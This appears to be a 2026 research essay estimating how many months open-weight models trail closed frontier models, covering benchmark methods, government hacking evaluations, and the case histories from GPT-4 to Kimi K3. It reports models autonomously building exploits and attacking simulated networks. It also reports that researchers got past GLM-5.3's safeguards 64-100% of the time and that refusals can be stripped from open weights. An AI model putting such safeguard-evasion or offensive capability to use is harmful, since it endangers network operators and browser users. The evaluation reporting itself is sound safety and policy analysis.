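Private testing can make open-weight models look worse than they are. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through another hosting company that promises to store nothing, instead of the developer's own service. The LessWrong researchers, METR and Epoch AI all do this. Hosting companies sometimes run a model with small faults that lower its scores and can be hard to detect. Closed models rarely have this problem because they run on their makers' own systems.

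CAISI avoids this problem by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. For GLM-5.2, it first checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published results on two public tests. It also found that omitting a small detail, a prompt Z.ai supplied for mathematics questions, lowered the model's scores by 5 to 10%. CAISI placed GLM-5.2's overall ability level with GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. It had previously put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Both lags are at or below the low end of the LessWrong range.

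Some of the private tests are also only partly private, and the leaks favour closed models. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems. To test closed models, the ARC Prize Foundation has to send its semi-private puzzles through the labs' services, which exposes the questions to those labs. If either kind of access raised closed models' scores, those models reached each score level too early and the measured lags are too long.

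The clocks are also biased, because the first model to reach a rung often gets there by luck. Suppose five closed models each score 48% on average, with random variation of about 2 points from one run of the test to the next. Each has a 16% chance of reaching the 50% rung, but the chance that at least one does is 58%. A single open-weight model of the same ability has only a 16% chance. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to start a clock early.

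The public figure of 4 to 6 months has a different flaw, which probably makes it too short. Developers themselves reported many of the public benchmark scores, including most of the MMLU scores and the open-weight results on Humanity's Last Exam, and they tend to choose favourable settings. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from who ran the tests rather than from which models had seen the questions.

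Nobody has measured how large these effects are. CAISI's results avoid the hosting problem and don't depend on first crossings, so for tasks that are hard to prepare for, six to eight months is a safer estimate of the lag than ten.

### Hacking tests in the summer of 2026

AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking ability in July 2026. It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill. AISI rated 18 of them as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 8 as needing ten years or more in the field, and the rest as somewhere in between. Each model had five attempts at every task.

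The second was a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI calls "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A model has to complete the steps alone and in order, so the test measures persistence and planning as well as technical skill.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which puts it almost seven months behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking even when it was new.

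AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. The two ranges overlap, and the newer one comes from two models. But AISI chose the 70 tasks from a larger set of 96 so that it could compare the new results with its older ones, which makes this some of the better evidence that followers' lag has shrunk in any skill.

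AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. It also gave every model the same amount of text to work with, rather than the same budget. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, but extra attempts don't help if the model always stops at the same step.

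Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the British and American institutes tested it together within a week. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it the best open-weight model at hacking so far, and still far behind the leaders:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
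| ExploitBench, full exploits out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| "The Last Ones", average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software. A full exploit gives the attacker control of the target. Kimi K3 completed no full exploits but earned a fair score from the early stages. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the figures for GLM-5.2's full exploits and the American models' overall score. Since ExploitBench is public, secret questions cannot explain the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models.

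The two institutes call their results preliminary. Moonshot AI had not yet published Kimi K3's weights, and the way it hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. The institutes also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the right-hand column shows more ability than an ordinary customer could get from those models.

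UK AISI and CAISI don't estimate Kimi K3's lag in months, but their results allow a rough estimate. The model beat GLM-5.2, whose hacking ability CAISI had found similar to that of February's Opus 4.6. It fell far short of the leading American models, whose big jump in hacking ability had come in April with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. That places Kimi K3 about three to five months behind when Moonshot AI announced it. The gap between scores of 0 and 20 mostly reflects how much the leaders gained in one spring, though it sounds like a much longer lead.

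### How GLM-5.3 closed most of the gap

AISI had left open whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump, and whether the jump marked the start of a faster trend. Kimi K3's results in July showed that open-weight models had not yet caught up, at least on the hardest attacks. A month earlier, the newsletter writer Uren (2026) had argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that they already had, so it no longer mattered whether Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview.

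It stayed premature for about two months. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, which Mythos Preview had been the first to do five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had restricted its own model, expecting others to reach the same level soon. A separate test by Irregular supports the general finding. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, which Pogorelec describes as the strongest result the company had recorded for an open-weight model.

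Z.ai improved on GLM-5.2 without training a new base model. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Z.ai reports that hacking skill grew faster than it expected during this stage, and that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on exploit benchmarks.

This gives a forward-looking lag, measured in hindsight. If the leaders had stopped in April, their lead in building exploits would have lasted about five months, provided that Z.ai learned nothing from the models the leaders released afterwards. On scaling01's trend for general capability, the Chinese developers would reach Mythos Preview's level only after eleven months, so a follower can catch up in one dangerous skill long before it catches up on average.

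Epoch AI's figures put the catch-up slightly later. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of the ECI built for hacking. In October 2026, he found GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). Mythos Preview scored 165, so on this index no open-weight model had matched it after six months. Meanwhile, the highest score had risen to 171, reached by both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

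Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how the hacking index works. The general index includes almost no hacking tests, so Epoch AI adds 34 of them and fits the whole model again. Holding the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed, it then estimates each model's capability a second time from the hacking results alone. Finally it stretches the results to fit the general index's scale.

Because of that last step, nobody can use the index to judge whether hacking has improved faster than mathematics or programming. The step doesn't affect the lag in months, which depends only on the models' order and release dates. A more serious weakness is that some models' scores come from only a few tests. Epoch AI also reviewed about fifteen hacking benchmarks for its study of Mythos Preview and found that most measure how well a model builds an exploit from a known flaw. It is therefore less clear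 how far followers trail in finding new flaws.

Two adjustments bring the October figure closer to the others. First, it includes the weeks since GLM-5.3 came out. CAISI had published its own assessment of the model by 17 September, and the same comparison on that date would have given a lag one month shorter, close to Anthropic's figure of five months. Second, Epoch AI's four-month average for general capability in the spring counted near ties as a match. The stricter rule, which compares best estimates as the hacking figure does, gave six months. On Epoch AI's own measures, it is therefore doubtful that the lag in hacking is longer than the lag in general capability.

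### Why the lag differs by skill

Testers examined GLM-5.2 more widely than most open-weight models, and its lag at release depended on what they tested:

| What the test measured | Tester | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| General usefulness (Intelligence Index) | yaroslavvb, from Artificial Analysis data | 3.4 |
| Narrow hacking tasks | AISI | 4 |
| Hacking, several benchmarks combined | CAISI | 4 |
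| All domains combined | CAISI | 6 |
| A long simulated network attack | AISI | almost 7 |

One explanation is that followers can learn only some of the leaders' skills through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In July the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and office work but little hacking. Kimi K3 could then match Western models on standard benchmarks and still fail to complete a single exploit.

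This fits Kimi K3 but fits the GLM models poorly. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, which is the opposite of what filtered distillation would produce. GLM-5.3 then made its largest gains on the kind of task that the filters block. Filters may slow a follower that relies on copying, but Z.ai evidently had another way to develop hacking skill. It most likely did so through programming, because Z.ai concentrated on it and much of hacking consists of reading and writing code.

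Epoch AI's furniture test is a useful comparison because safety filters don't block questions about furniture. Open-weight models lagged by about seven months on it, as long as in any of the hacking results, so safety filters aren't needed to explain a lag of that length. Followers may have put less work into images, which matter less than programming in the benchmarks that attract attention.

The lag also seems to be greater on longer tasks. AISI's narrow tasks and its simulated network both test hacking, but the lag was nearly three months greater on the network, which is the longer test. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the network up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the technical skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few tests of this kind.

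### Dangerous skills and the length of a pause

If a pause is meant to keep dangerous abilities out of reach while defences improve, it stops serving that purpose once any follower gains those abilities, even one that is weak at everything else. Several developers are trying to catch up at once, so the time available depends on the first to succeed. The best open-weight model at hacking was GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in September. A lag averaged over skills or developers will overstate the time available whenever one follower is ahead of that average in a dangerous skill.

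For hacking, what a model can do matters more than its rank. Kimi K3 was far behind the leaders in July, yet it completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access. The simulated network has no active defenders, though real networks often do. In October, researchers at Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, before users received the security updates. The frontier was 11 points higher on the hacking index by then, but that did not make Firefox users any less vulnerable.

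An open-weight model is also more dangerous than a closed model with the same skills. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple methods that failed against Claude. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, and that SaferAI put it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on those tasks. CAISI, however, found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, though it refused none of the exploit-building tasks and answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Even when an open-weight model does refuse, anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals.

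The lag in hacking is the wrong measure for other purposes, such as a pause prompted by fear of AI that could take over AI research. The leaders would then need to know how far followers trail in research, which none of these tests measures. The nearest evidence comes from Epoch AI's 11 office tasks and METR's time horizons. Open-weight models did badly on the office tasks. On time horizons, the reader who noted the missing tests placed Kimi K2 level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model about nine months older. Both results suggest a longer lead in research than in hacking, but the first comes from a small trial and the second is a single result from 2025.

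## How particular leads were closed, from GPT-4 to Kimi K3

Averages over many models don't show how long any one lead lasted. The length of a single lead is the number of months from the release of a closed model that was clearly ahead at the time until an open-weight model matched it. This forward-looking lag can be known only after the open-weight model has caught up.

### GPT-4, March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Meta's Llama 2, released that July, was well behind even OpenAI's previous model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scoring 40 to its 76 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for the period. Over the next year Meta increased its training compute almost fiftyfold to produce Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the model, which had a deliberately simple design and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens (fragments of words). TIME reported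 that a 2024 Epoch AI study found Meta took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 405B.

In Meta's own comparison, Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-4 on 14 of 16 tests, tied on one and lost on one. It led by 74% to 65% on competition mathematics and by 51% to 41% on graduate-level science. Meta used a January 2024 version of GPT-4, so Llama 3.1 was probably well ahead of the original, which other developers had already matched. DeepSeek-V2 reached GPT-4's ECI score after about 14 months. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI measured a score of 33% for both GPT-4's June 2023 version and Mixtral 8x22B, which the French company Mistral released in April 2024. Depending on the test, GPT-4's lead lasted between 13 and 16 months.

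Llama 3.1 405B's backward-looking lag was much shorter. Epoch AI gives it an ECI score of 128, the same as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released only 71 days earlier. The two lags differ because the frontier had barely moved for a year. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. Followers therefore had an almost fixed level to reach, much as they would in a pause, and they still needed more than a year. They also started from much further behind than the followers of 2026, so catching up would probably take less time today.

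Meta caught up with GPT-4 partly by using a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10^25. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25, probably more than GPT-4. But DeepSeek-V2 took about 1 × 10^24, roughly a twentieth of the GPT-4 estimate, and reached GPT-4's level two months before Meta's model did.

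### o1-preview, September 2024

OpenAI's o1-preview was the first widely known reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1, released about 4.3 months later in January 2025, matched o1-preview on several tests.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, explains how it did this. DeepSeek started with V3, the general model it had released in December, and first trained a version called R1-Zero without any human examples of reasoning. It used problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and a program scored each one for correctness and format. The training method then compared every answer with the rest of its group:

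A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the score of answer i, mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the 16 scores, and A_i is the answer's advantage. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones and less likely to write answers like the wrong ones.

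DeepSeek repeated this step 10,400 times. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer as it learned to check its own work. The answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added written examples and further training to produce R1.

How much of OpenAI's lead R1 closed depends on how broad the tests are. DeepSeek published results on 11 benchmarks for R1 and the finished o1, which OpenAI had released in December, and Epoch AI's Ege Erdil counted six wins for o1. Erdil judged the two similar for most uses but thought o1 was probably somewhat better, since developers tend to publish flattering results. On Cloutier and colleagues' composite, R1 was still 12 points short, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with the May 2025 update, R1-0528. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a study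 based on WeirdML, called R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but found that it had not fully caught up. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Kimi K3*, put DeepSeek about eight months behind overall at that time, although it had matched some important features faster. DeepSeek therefore took four months to copy the new method's results on problems with checkable answers, and about twice as long to match the whole model.

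DeepSeek moved quickly partly because it already had most of what it needed. Erdil thinks most of the difficulty lies in building a good, cheap base model such as V3, and DeepSeek had developed the ingredients for one over 2024. The new training stage was also still cheap enough for a follower to afford. In January 2025, Amodei wrote in an essay quoted by Epoch AI that every company was spending little on this stage, and that raising the amount from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

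Other labs may have copied the method even faster. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced it within about two weeks of o1's announcement. A researcher told Scientific American that DeepSeek could also have learned from OpenAI's outputs, but that other labs' attempts to repeat the recipe suggest it works without those outputs.

### How much compute R1 and o1 took

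Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training o1 took ten times as much, 4 × 10^25. The R1 figure is fairly reliable, but Ho calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate".

Most of R1's compute went into training V3. The usual rule is 6 FLOP for each token of training text and each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for any one token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

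6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Erdil then had to guess how much compute the reasoning stage used, because DeepSeek hadn't yet said how many answers the model wrote per step. Using the settings from an earlier DeepSeek paper, Erdil assumed 65,536 answers per step for 8,000 steps, which gave about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports 512 answers per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5 million answers in total, while Erdil's assumptions imply more than 500 million. Even if the answers were four times as long as Erdil assumed, R1-Zero's reasoning stage would have used only about 4% of the compute Erdil estimated.

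*DeepSeek R1*, a technical summary, lists about 147,000 hours of chip time for everything DeepSeek did to turn V3 into R1. Training V3 took about 2.7 million hours on the same type of chip, so the later stages added only about 5%. R1's total training compute is therefore probably closer to 3 × 10^24 than to 4 × 10^24 FLOP. These figures exclude failed runs and experiments, which a follower also has to pay for.

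The estimate for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the reasoning stage. OpenAI has confirmed neither, and Epoch AI's data table lists GPT-4o's compute as unknown. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4's training compute spans a factor of five, and the uncertainty for o1 is presumably at least as wide. R1 could have taken anywhere from a few times to several dozen times less compute than o1.

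### DeepSeek's later releases in 2025

The gap grew again after R1. DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December, but none of them passed OpenAI's o3 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI had released o3, the successor to o1, that April, so V3.2 was more than seven months behind when it came out, compared with about four months for R1 on the tests where it did best. Moonshot AI finally passed o3 with Kimi K2.5.

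That comparison exaggerates the change, because the ECI is broader than the tests on which R1 matched o1-preview. But Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion by following each release. He lists ten releases and announcements between R1 and Kimi K3 that could have set off another panic about China, including R1-0528, V3.1 and V3.2, and finds that none fundamentally changed the situation. For a while during that time, China looked quite far behind.

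R1 also came out at an unusually favourable time for DeepSeek. According to Mowshowitz, DeepSeek released it as soon as it was usable, just before a series of American releases, and within two weeks it was clear that the American labs were still ahead. *DeepSeek-R1* listed faults that the company had not had time to fix, and R1-0528 fixed them. A comparison in late January 2025 therefore showed DeepSeek at its best, shortly before the American labs released their next models.

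By the summer of 2026, Mowshowitz thought the gap was smaller than it had ever been. According to scaling01, Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index since about August to October 2025. yaroslavvb's series on the same index also shows a much smaller lag in 2026 than at the end of 2024, though its starting point is doubtful. Most likely, the gap widened for most of 2025 and narrowed again in 2026.

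### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3 ranked first in front-end coding, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Axios cited such rankings in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made the same argument in a report titled *China has caught up in frontier AI*. The gap had conventionally been estimated at six to eight months, but Fedasiuk wrote that it was now close to "a matter of weeks", according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* He told The Washington Post that if the trend continued, the United States and China would compete over deploying frontier AI and no longer over building it.

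"Weeks" accurately describes Kimi K3's lag on one index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On that index, scaling01 put the model between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind, which are the 37 and 49 days since the releases of Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The trend lines on the same index were about three months apart.

Moonshot AI conceded that Kimi K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, though its admirers claimed more. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or agent tasks, none covered hacking, biology or long documents, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics among them. In Epoch AI's early results on FrontierMath, Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the model's brittleness suggested tuning to benchmarks,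 but in *Import AI 465* he credited it with matching or only just trailing the leaders on most of the usual tests.

Kimi K3 has a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, which scaling01 calculated from Epoch AI's and Moonshot AI's results. That score is between those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The 90% interval is 153.9 to 158.2. At the top of that range, Kimi K3 would equal GPT-5.4 Pro and be 4.4 months behind. At the bottom, it would be about level with the models OpenAI released in December 2025, seven months before Kimi K3.

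Most people who looked beyond the rankings gave an answer within that range or close to it:

- Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, thought the gap had shrunk from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five.
- Dean Ball of OpenAI found Kimi K3 about as good at agentic coding as the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, which would make it between three and a half and six and a half months behind.
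- Mowshowitz's median guess was six months, with a minimum of four.

Mowshowitz thought Kimi K3 was closer to the leaders in post-training than in pre-training. He cited the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who judged its pre-training to be about eight months behind, based on how well the model does mathematics without writing out its reasoning. If that is right, part of Kimi K3's apparent progress came from post-training, which is cheaper to copy.

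Lambert builds and promotes open models and Ball works for a closed lab, so their interests are opposed, yet their estimates overlap. Four to six months is a better estimate of Kimi K3's lag than "weeks". It is still shorter than the eight months CAISI had measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring, although Kimi K3's measured lag might also have been longer on a broader set of unpublished tests.

Amodei's estimate covered only the most dangerous hacking abilities, in which he said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* compared this estimate with the release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later to show how quickly an American lead can shrink. But Kimi K3 was weak at hacking, so it was poor evidence against his estimate. GLM-5.3 was a better test. It trailed by five months in building complete exploits, slightly less than Amodei's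 range, and by six to seven months on Epoch AI's hacking index, at the low end of that range. His lower figure was about right, and no evidence so far supports the upper one.

### When followers would match Mythos Preview

In July, scaling01 estimated when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview's general capability, a forecast that can be checked against events. Epoch AI had no ECI score for Mythos Preview, so scaling01 converted published results from Anthropic's own version of the index and got 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, scored 160.

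The forecast extends each developer's past trend until it reaches 161. Moonshot AI had been gaining 13.8 points a year. Kimi K3 was 5.5 points short, and at that rate it takes nearly five months to gain 5.5 points, which leads to December. The fitted lines give slightly different dates because Kimi K3's score doesn't lie exactly on them:

| Trend | Date of reaching 161 | Months after Mythos Preview | 90% interval in months |
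|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 | 7.1 to 10.6 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 | 6.6 to 12.5 |
| All Chinese developers | 7 March 2027 | 11.0 | 8.7 to 14.4 |

The months count from Mythos Preview's launch on 7 April 2026. The intervals are too narrow, at least for the combined trend, because they leave out the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score. If its true score were 158, Moonshot AI would reach it more than two months sooner, and if it were 166, more than four months later.

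Moonshot AI seems to have caught up with Mythos Preview sooner than forecast. Kimi K3.1 Pro, available from 23 October, matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. No earlier closed model had reached that score, so Kimi K3.1 Pro must have passed Fable 5, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview on the ECI. That would mean Mythos Preview's lead in general capability lasted about six and a half months, two months less than forecast.

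This inference relies on two different scales, and Artificial Analysis has tended to rate Chinese models more generously. The Progress Index matched Kimi K3 with the frontier of late April, while the ECI matched it with that of February or early March. If the same gap of about two months applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would match the frontier of late June or early July on the ECI. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so the conclusion still holds, though narrowly.

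Even so, a model can equal Mythos Preview's average score without having the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz argued in July that Mythos Preview was in a different category from GPT-5.6 Sol because it could combine many steps and attack systems on its own at scale. GLM-5.3 had shown part of that ability by September, but in October it still scored below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index, so the lead on that measure had already lasted more than six months.

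### New methods and larger scale

Put side by side, the cases show how much the length of a lead depends on what counts as matching it:

| Closed model | Matched by | Months later | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V2 | 14 | ECI |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | Epoch AI's 2024 study |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | ECI |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | 7 | Cloutier and colleagues' composite |
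| o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 | 4 | Several reasoning tests |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.5 | Cloutier and colleagues' composite |
| o3 | Kimi K2.5 | 9 | ECI |
| Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 | 5 | Building complete exploits |
| Mythos Preview | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 6.5 | Inferred from the Progress Index |

A common reading of this history is that followers copy new methods quickly but take longer to match gains from scale, because scale requires chips and money as well as knowledge. The best evidence comes from o1 and o3. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the training compute of o1, which Epoch AI says almost certainly refers to the reasoning stage alone. DeepSeek copied o1's method in about four months, but it took a Chinese developer more than nine months to match o3. The long delay in matching GPT-4 also fits this reading, since Meta had to increase its compute almost fiftyfold.

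The contrast is weaker than it looks. On Cloutier and colleagues' composite, matching o1-preview took 8.5 months, nearly as long as matching o3 took on the ECI. The four-month catch-up was only on the kind of problem the new method was designed for. Followers can also sometimes replace scale with efficiency, as DeepSeek-V2 did when it caught up with GPT-4 using a fraction of that model's estimated compute.

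Lambert sees R1 as a quick switch to a new method, and Kimi K3 as the result of steady work on known ingredients such as data, architecture and size. Moonshot AI says that its changes since Kimi K2 made training about 2.5 times as efficient. By this account, a Chinese developer came within four to six months of the frontier by scaling up, which does not fit the common reading. Mowshowitz doubts that Moonshot AI can soon repeat such a large increase in size. The American labs may already have gone further, since Mythos Preview is rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Kimi K3.

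How long a lead lasts during a pause could depend on which of these two kinds of progress came just before it. Leaders that stopped just after inventing a cheap new method might keep their advantage on its main tasks for only a few months, as OpenAI did with o1-preview. After a large increase in scale, the lead could last longer, particularly if followers were short of chips. We can't tell from these cases how much longer, because in every case except GPT-4's, the leaders soon released better models, which followers could study while catching up with the old one.

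## Second-tier companies and unreleased models

Comparisons of open and closed models treat the closed labs as one group and count only released models. But if one lab pauses alone, another closed lab can overtake it within weeks, and a lab with a stronger unreleased model has a longer lead than its public scores indicate.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

In mid-November 2026, OpenAI and Google were at most three weeks behind Anthropic. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's newest model 65 on the Intelligence Index, the highest score of any model. On 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Both scores were higher than the best score from three weeks earlier, which was 58.

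On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the public lead went back and forth between OpenAI and Anthropic for most of 2026:

| Model | Available to the public | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April | 159 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June | 160 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 9 July | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September | 164 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | by 4 September | 166 |

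Between April and September, no public model held the lead for more than 54 days. Some of these lead changes may not be real, because the scores are close together and uncertain. Fable 5's score, for instance, could be anywhere from 158 to 165.

The restricted Claude Mythos Preview held its lead for longer. scaling01 estimates that it has an ECI score of 161. If Anthropic had paused on 7 April, when it launched the model, OpenAI would have first passed that score with a public model three months later, when it released GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 would have passed Mythos Preview after 16 days if the true score were 158, and GPT-6 Astra would have matched it after about five months if the true score were 166.

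OpenAI and Anthropic also lead in different skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, but 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1 with 167. The pattern continued in November, when Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models for *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, using 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

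Google's position changed far more. In July, scaling01 placed it behind the best Chinese developers. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it seventh, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI (xAI, the maker of Grok), Moonshot AI and Z.ai. By 17 November, less than eleven weeks later, Google was third and within five points of the lead. Kan and colleagues called its next model, Gemini 4 Neon, an impressive improvement but still overrated.

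### Meta, xAI and Amazon

Meta has been two to four months behind for most of 2026. In April, Epoch AI scored Meta's Muse Spark model between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, then four months old, and Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old.

By early September, Meta and xAI were both about three months behind the leading labs. On the version of the Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis introduced that month, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48, Fable 5 scored 50 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47. On the previous version, xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 61 and Fable 5 scored 62 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fable 5, public since 9 June, was the earliest model to score at least as high as Meta's and xAI's models.

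xAI had been closer before. When it released Grok 4 in July 2025, the model scored 147.4 on the ECI, marginally above OpenAI's o3. The comparison from September 2026 is the latest one for Grok, and the lag would have doubled by December if xAI had released nothing better.

Meta's newer Muse Wonder, released in October, scored 44 on the current version of the Intelligence Index, 21 points below Fable 5.2. The best score on this version rose from 57 for GPT-6 Astra in early September to 65 for Fable 5.2 in November, or three to four points a month. At that rate, a 21-point gain would take five to seven months. A comparison with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests a shorter lag. Kimi scored 46, only 2 points more than Muse Wonder, and Raschka found it three months behind on the Progress Index, another scale from the company that publishes the Intelligence Index.

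The lower half of that range, three to five months, is more likely. The score of 44 is for Muse Wonder. Meta's other new model, Muse Wonder Full, beat every rival on one of the index's nine tests and nearly tied for first place in office work. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* rates Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points. Opus 5.5 came out a month before the other two.

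Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped that office-work test when it rebuilt the Intelligence Index on 27 October, and raised the share of tests with private questions or answers to 60%. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the best closed model on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one. The change of tests, rather than new closed models, therefore explains most of the difference between the two gaps that commentators quoted in the autumn. The gap has since grown to 19 points, with Fable 5.2 at 65. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also lost ground in the rebuild, going from a tie with GPT-6 Astra on the old version to 7 points behind it on the new one.

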